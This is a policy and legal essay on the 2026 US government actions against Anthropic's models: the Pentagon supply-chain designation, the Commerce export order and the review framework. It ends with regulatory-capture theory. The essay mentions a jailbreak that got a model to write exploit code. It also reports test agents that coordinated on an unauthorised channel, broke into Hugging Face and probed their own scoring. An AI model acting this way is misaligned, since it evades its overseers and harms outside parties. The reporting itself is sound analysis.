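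Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. Buyers also cannot find every hidden flaw in a model by inspecting its weights, so they have to trust the company that trained it far more than they have to trust a steelmaker.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that it could. They are weaker evidence for Hegseth's claim that Anthropic had a veto over military operations. Claude's training did make it refuse some requests, but the two exclusions in the contract were only promises. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions.

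### What the two statutes say

Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign powers would plant faulty parts or malicious code in military systems. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to procurement across the government. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a company challenges a § 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court but takes a § 4713 designation straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

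Both statutes define a supply-chain risk as the chance that someone will interfere with a product or system, but in different words.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
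| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might interfere with | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information-technology products that agencies buy |

An adversary is an opponent, and subverting something means undermining it, usually in secret. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the older law describe the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". That description doesn't easily fit an American company that openly states what its product won't do.

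The argument under § 4713 was about the word "manipulate", since "any person" covers everybody. To manipulate can mean to tamper with something dishonestly, but a pilot also manipulates the controls of an aircraft. Lawyers often read a general term at the end of a list in the light of the specific ones before it, so that a sign forbidding "knives, guns or other objects" does not forbid hats. On that reading, "otherwise manipulate" means something close to sabotage. But "extract data" is in the same list and implies no particular motive, and Congress chose "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the earlier law, both of which support a broader reading.

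### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She held that § 3252 is about covert attacks and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon must test and approve any new version before installing it. The government offered no rebuttal, dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the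 government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models.

The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael had attributed the loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as direct evidence that speech had motivated the designation. The government then raised the same-decision defence from *Mt. Healthy*, arguing that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for two years and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's own theory also weakened its defence, because signing the contract would not have removed a danger of secret tampering.

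Lin also found signs of pretext, citing the Supreme Court's census decision. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth had ordered the result, and his friendly email came the day after the designation. From April, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. Lin also found that the government had violated due process, because Anthropic had no chance to respond before the ban. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

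The government won on a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed the claims against agencies that had not carried out the ban.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, but they were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. Their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), did not decide who was right.

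On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude within the meaning of § 4713 simply by training it to refuse certain tasks, so the risk that it would do so was a "certainty", as RedState quotes him. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other statute.

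The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found "no causal connection" between it and the exclusion. According to the National Law Review, they reasoned that the Pentagon had never retaliated during years of such advocacy, had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits, and had acted only when the company refused the contract term.

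Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her opinion, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the rest of the list. Under a broader reading, she argued, the references to sabotage and malice would be redundant, and the government could call any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

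Lawyers for contractors share her concern. The National Law Review analysis points out that a software company would "deny" its product to the government if it cut off service for non-payment, and that routine updates might count as manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics company would be a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint. The majority would presumably answer that the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But courts are likely to defer to him on both findings.

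President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, President Biden appointed Lin, and President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. Party may explain some of the disagreement, but not Henderson's dissent.

### Did the criticism cause the exclusion?

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, but their findings on speech are hard to reconcile. The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's finding is the meeting on 24 February, where Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused the term. Amodei publicly refused two days later, so his public refusal can't have caused the threat. However, the January essay, the interview and the press coverage came early enough to have caused it.

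The finding of no causal connection still goes too far. In the document on which the Pentagon based its decision, Michael listed the company's conduct in the press among his reasons for raising its risk level. It would have been easier to defend a finding that speech played some part but that the Pentagon would have excluded Claude anyway. That seems quite likely for a ban limited to the Pentagon's own systems, since Hegseth wanted the term in every contract and Anthropic would not accept it.

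A quiet disagreement over contract terms seems unlikely to have led the president to ban Claude from every federal agency, or Hegseth to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic at all. Only Lin ruled on those two measures, which matter most to her case, and her finding of retaliation is strongest for them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, for which the Pentagon had a much better explanation.

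### The six tests applied

Hegseth's January memorandum did announce a general rule in advance, and it covered every AI contract. But the rule was about contract terms, and a supplier that refuses a buyer's terms normally just loses the sale. Three days before the deadline, Anthropic first heard that it would be treated as a security risk if it refused. It could not have guessed this from past practice, because the Pentagon had cleared it for classified work while the same usage exclusions were in force.

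The government filed its whole record in public, so its evidence could be checked independently, and its most alarming claim failed that check. The D.C. Circuit could uphold the designation without that claim because nobody disputes that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and supplies new versions of it. These facts prove that the company can shape what future versions do, but they are not evidence that it would secretly tamper with one.

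Whether the Pentagon treated Anthropic consistently with other developers depends on which similarities count. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the D.C. Circuit's reading they all manipulate their products, yet the Pentagon designated only Anthropic. The government can reply that its other suppliers had accepted its terms. Hegseth told Amodei that those suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei then told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal was "safety theater", and that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Lin did not examine the terms of OpenAI's deal. If they allow the Pentagon any lawful use of the model, the two companies differed in the way that mattered to the Pentagon, but if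 they contain limits much like Anthropic's, the case that the Pentagon acted out of political favour becomes considerably stronger.

Removing Claude from military systems fits the danger that the Pentagon described. The D.C. Circuit thought a "clean break" was reasonable because reviewing each use separately would be slow and expensive. The six-month transition looks odd for an urgent threat, but removing a widely used tool overnight during a war might have been more dangerous than keeping it. The order to contractors cannot be defended in this way, and the government conceded that it had no basis in any statute. The government-wide ban also covered agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency. By April, according to press reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. The D.C. Circuit considered the government's continuing work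 with Anthropic too limited to undermine the designation.

The exclusion does worst on the requirement that the decision-maker have no stake in the outcome. Pentagon regulations for § 3252 call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He testified that a reorganisation had given the job to his office, which had the technical expertise. That may be so, but it does not explain why nobody outside the negotiation reviewed his conclusion. The threat of designation also gave the Pentagon leverage over the contract, whether or not Claude was dangerous.

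Anthropic had no hearing before the designations, but it could challenge them afterwards. It asked the Pentagon to reconsider, without success, and obtained an injunction in California 17 days after suing. The majority in Washington doubted that the designation had hurt the company much, since its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to such evidence because her injunction had been blocking much of the ban.

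On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the § 4713 order as binding in the meantime. They cannot use Claude in work for the Pentagon but can use it for unrelated business.

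## The June 2026 export order and government say over model releases

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic's models too risky for its own use, which limited what the government and its contractors could buy. In June the Commerce Department declared two newer Anthropic models too risky for foreigners to use, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce order exercised a much larger power, because it limited what a developer could sell to anyone.

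### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so the company offered it only to a small group of approved defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

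At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad or on Anthropic's own staff in California. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night.

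The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private instrument that Commerce often uses to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers and that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. President Trump turned down British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

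On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter, which let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with weaker safeguards came back first, though only for approved organisations.

Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

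### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

In his first letter, Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and did not mention any flaw in them. But officials told reporters the reason was that another company had found a jailbreak, a way past the models' safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power.

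An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) added that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, similarly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic mentions no such request in its two public statements. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

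All of these fears could be genuine, but they call for different remedies. A faulty safeguard needs repair, unprepared government systems need time to prepare, and a threat from Chinese military intelligence is a reason to block users in China, not in Britain. Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic repaired the safeguard, which suggests the jailbreak was the main concern.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the night the order came, disputed how much the jailbreak mattered. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known ones. Anthropic argued that if this was enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

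After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It gave the same task to at least eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them produced the same demonstration. A new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

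The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But two days after the order, a group of cybersecurity experts made much the same point in an open letter to Lutnick. Many of them used other models for this kind of work every day.

Hoefer describes two standards a government could use to decide when to restrict a model. It could restrict a model based on how much it adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first standard. The case for the second, stricter standard is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

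A defender of the order could go further and say that the flaws Amazon found were irrelevant. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so only safeguards keep the public from the more dangerous version, and someone got past one of them within days. Anthropic itself expects that people will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This is a serious argument for caution about releasing such models at all, but it doesn't explain the withdrawal very well, because a universal jailbreak was still possible after 30 June.

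Restricting a model too tightly carries a security risk. William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. But he thinks loose controls fail too, because exported technology leaks to China and Russia, and he doubts that any technical fix is permanent.

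### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export rules apply when somebody sends a controlled item abroad, or releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, which stay on a server. So the order was lawful as applied to ordinary users only if access by itself counts as an export or a release.

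Past practice suggests that export rules don't cover remote access to a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export bureau, BIS, treated remote use of software as outside its rules. All three were still on its website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The House's January bill on cloud services would also have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

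The government would probably point to distillation in reply, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, selling answers gradually transfers the technology.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. Experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the rules should treat distillation, which is also laborious, any differently.

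Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better theory. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing working attack code might therefore be an export even if access to the model is not. He called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The published text didn't use this theory, since it named the two models but didn't specify any particular kind of answer.

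Commerce also cited a military intelligence rule that applies to a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and used it to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but says that a worldwide requirement on this ground has no precedent. Commerce had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, although barring them could have excluded some of the people needed to repair the safeguard.

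A court may never settle whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Even the quick injunction that Anthropic won against the Pentagon in March took 17 days, about as long as this whole episode. An order of doubtful legality can achieve its purpose before a judge rules on it, particularly if the company obeys at once and negotiates.

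R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, as with chips. That seems wrong for a hosted model, since Anthropic's servers were a very good chokepoint and both models were off by midnight. However, the order couldn't separate foreigners from Americans.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI in June to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability, and that OpenAI had been discussing the release with them since before Anthropic's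 shutdown.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials names and the officials replied with comments, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presents the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. It adds that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

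| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Form | Export letter backed by penalties | Request |
| Reason officials gave the press | A way past the safeguards | "Mythos-like" ability |
| Who had access | Nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Way out | Repaired safeguard and commitments to the government | Further testing, with wider release planned within weeks |

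### A voluntary framework and Gold Eagle

The administration had a policy on reviewing models before the export order. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. On 2 June he signed what BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls a scaled-back version. It is unclear how much he had cut. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

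The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the three agencies also set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance.

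Ten days after signing it, the administration used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Lutnick wrote in a post announcing the end of that requirement that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was more explicit at a House hearing in July. Asked by a congressman whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he answered that developers now knew BIS could use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they ignored the order's process, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Once officials mention such a sanction, the process is voluntary more on paper than in practice, though the government can fairly say that without one it would review only the developers that least need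 it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime.

CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that by mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use restricted models, under a programme called Gold Eagle (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Until then Anthropic had chosen who joined Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House says participation is voluntary, which CNBC's sources dispute.

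Officials have a good argument for checking these lists, because intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service has penetrated a company when the developer does not. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos earlier in the year, and that the administration considered export controls until Anthropic revoked the company's access.

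However, government approval of customers extends executive control well beyond a handful of developers. A bank that gets Mythos 5 can find and fix security flaws in its software before a rival bank can, and attackers may target the rival instead. A hospital chain, a newspaper or a state government that wants the best defensive tools now has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, even if it has never sold anything to the federal government.

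### Whether secrecy helps the largest companies

The agencies finished the review framework on 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. That month it showed the framework to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for its release, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). They argued in a letter that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

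Only companies that have read the framework can plan their tests, staffing and launch dates around it. The delay also hurts small firms more, because a large developer can keep selling its older models during a 30-day review, while a start-up with one product earns nothing from it in that time. Developers that publish their weights also can't release a model to 20 trusted partners first and still call it open. Sacks had wanted the order to be voluntary so that the biggest laboratories could not capture the process, but an unpublished framework shown mainly to large companies risks the same outcome.

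However, the framework is supposed to cover only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. A start-up whose model falls below the threshold would avoid the burden. The June restrictions applied to two of the largest developers, while everyone else kept selling. The incumbents' advantage is therefore probably modest for now. It would grow if the threshold stayed fixed while cheaper training brought more companies above it, and a small developer can't prepare for that without knowing where the threshold is.

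A published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to try, and a developer could train its model to score just under the limit. These are reasons to keep the tests secret, but not the procedure. The government could keep the test questions secret and still say who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200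 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

The July incident is the best evidence that the danger is real. Nobody told the agents to attack an outside company, and the developer took a week to learn that they had. The incident makes an official's worry in June about models with advanced hacking skills look more reasonable.

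The break-in supports some kinds of oversight much better than others. It happened during a developer's own testing, so security standards for internal testing might have prevented it, but a rule about which customers or nationalities may use a model would not have. It also happened a month after the order against Anthropic, so it could not have been a reason for that order, and the developer involved had just cooperated with the government's request.

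### Equal treatment and stated evidence

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking what "principled distinctions, if any" Commerce was drawing between Anthropic's models and others. Anthropic said GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could find the same flaws, but Commerce sent OpenAI no letter. The government can answer that a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would expose Mythos, while a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would expose only that model.

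GPT-5.6 is the fairer comparison because its hacking ability was close to that of Mythos, and this comparison makes the government's actions easier to defend. It restricted both companies' models within two weeks of each other. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused a request, it was also normal for the government to order Anthropic but only ask OpenAI, since regulators usually turn to compulsion when a request fails.

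Even so, officials could have given Anthropic a few days to separate its users, or a written account of the flaw to work on. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2026) that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta against Anthropic". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But Hegseth didn't issue the order, and his reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives. The restriction of GPT-5.6 makes a pure vendetta unlikely, though it does less to explain why Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice.

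The order does worse on evidence, because the letter described no flaw and Commerce published no analysis afterwards. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He said that no other department had reviewed the letter, because the law doesn't require it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that Commerce treated as inadequate. Commerce could reply that even very strong safeguards are not enough for a model like Mythos, but it would then have to explain why it let Fable 5 return.

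Gold Eagle is even harder to assess because it has no published criteria. When officials turn a company away, neither the company nor a journalist or judge can tell whether it failed a security check or offended someone.

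## Theories of regulatory capture and the statistical evidence on political ties

When an agency won't explain a decision, outsiders can still compare hundreds of its decisions to see whether firms with political ties do better than firms without them. Researchers have made such comparisons using tariff exemptions, mergers, safety inspections and share prices. A difference may reflect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, or rent extraction, in which officials threaten firms with harm to get money, support or compliance from them.

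### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and that it mainly benefits them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though nearly everyone now associates it with Stigler.

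Stigler started from the state's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry that can use this power can ask for subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. He thought most industries prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because new firms would enter to share any subsidy. In trucking, for example, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades even though freight grew enormously and the government received more than 5,000 licence applications a year.

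Stigler estimated that US quotas on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. The quotas cost each of about 200 million Americans roughly $25 a year. If 100 oil companies had shared the $2.5 billion gain equally, each would have made $25 million. A company will pay for lobbyists and campaigns to protect $25 million, but hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took the idea that compact groups organise more successfully from the economist Mancur Olson.

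The official reason for the quotas was national defence. Stigler argued that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profit.

Stigler's statistical evidence came from truck weight limits in 48 states in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Together these factors explained half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But an honest official would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so only part of this pattern is evidence of private influence.

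Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman published a more moderate version of the theory in 1976. In Peltzman's model, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers, so he sets a price between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The last increase up to the monopoly price would lose him more votes from consumers than the industry's support could win him. The industry therefore gains from regulation but rarely gets everything it wants.

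Peltzman later pointed out that rules with real benefits can also protect large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the industry. The 30-day review of frontier models could have the same effect.

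### Hidden information and shared outlook

In Stigler's account, voters don't know enough to stop the industry. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained in 1991 how an industry can also exploit what the legislature doesn't know. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs. Suppose the legislature believes a service costs 100 to provide and sets the firm's payment accordingly, but the agency discovers that it costs only 80. The firm gains 20 if the agency keeps quiet, so it can offer officials anything worth up to 20 in return, such as well-paid jobs later.

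The legislature can make the secret less valuable by paying the firm closer to its actual costs. The firm then gains less from the agency's silence, but it also has less reason to cut costs. For AI, the valuable secret would more likely be a test result than a cost. If officials learn that a model's safeguards are weaker than the developer claims, and nobody else can run the test, the developer may benefit greatly from their silence.

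Industry can also overwhelm an agency with information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how companies can submit so much technical material that only other well-funded companies can keep up with the argument.

James Kwak, a legal scholar, applied his account of "cultural capture" to financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire them and meet them socially. Officials may then sincerely believe that what suits the industry also serves the public, so capture requires no secret or payment. The earlier hypothetical official whose friends sold access to closed models fits this account. Kwak's mechanism is plausible in AI, where few people understand the technology and many of them know one another. But it is hard to test, because sincere agreement looks the same whether friendship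 or good evidence produced it.

### Threats and bargains

Fred McChesney, an economist and lawyer, argued in 1987 that Stigler's followers had considered only the favours politicians sell to firms. Politicians can also threaten to impose costs on a firm and take payment for not doing so.

Suppose a legislator proposes a rule that would cost a firm 30 and has a 50% chance of passing. The firm's expected loss is 15, so it would pay up to 15 to avert the rule. If it gives the legislator 10 in campaign support and he withdraws the proposal, the firm is 5 better off on average than if the threat had continued, but 10 worse off than if he had never made it. Because no rule was passed, a researcher looking for special treatment will find that the firm faces the same rules as before.

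If the legislator can persuade the firm that the rule has a 90% chance of passing, averting it is worth up to 27 to the firm. A politician who wants money therefore gains by making the threat convincing, and may never want the rule itself. The firm will pay less if it expects him to bring the proposal back next year. It may also refuse to pay because it thinks he is bluffing, although an official who threatens several firms has a reason to punish one of them so that the others believe him.

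Capture can leave the same record of a payment and no rule, since a company might pay 10 to kill a rule that would have protected the public. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need to know whether the official ever meant to pass the rule and whether the public needed it.

*Politicians and Firms* (1994), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, describes a bargain that benefits both a politician and a firm at the public's expense. The politician uses public money to pay the firm for something unprofitable, such as extra jobs for his supporters. If keeping a plant open costs the firm 10 and the government gives it a subsidy of 12, the firm gains 2, the politician gains grateful voters, and taxpayers lose 12. Shleifer and Vishny found that if the two can bargain freely, including by paying bribes, they reach the same level of employment whoever formally controls the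 firm. This is a good theoretical reason not to judge a government's influence by its shareholding.

The approval of the U.S. Steel takeover looks like this kind of bargain, except that the government gave permission for the sale instead of a subsidy and received promises about plants and jobs in return. The payments for Nvidia's chip licences are closer to extraction, although the money goes to the Treasury, whereas the politicians in McChesney's theory collect it for themselves. Neither comparison shows what officials intended. McChesney's argument also applies to BIS's warning to developers about the voluntary review, since the warning can work even if BIS never sends another letter.

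### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. They compare diagnosing capture to investigating a murder. If neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should investigate the son, but the argument alone would not justify convicting him.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition of capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry intentionally caused this shift.

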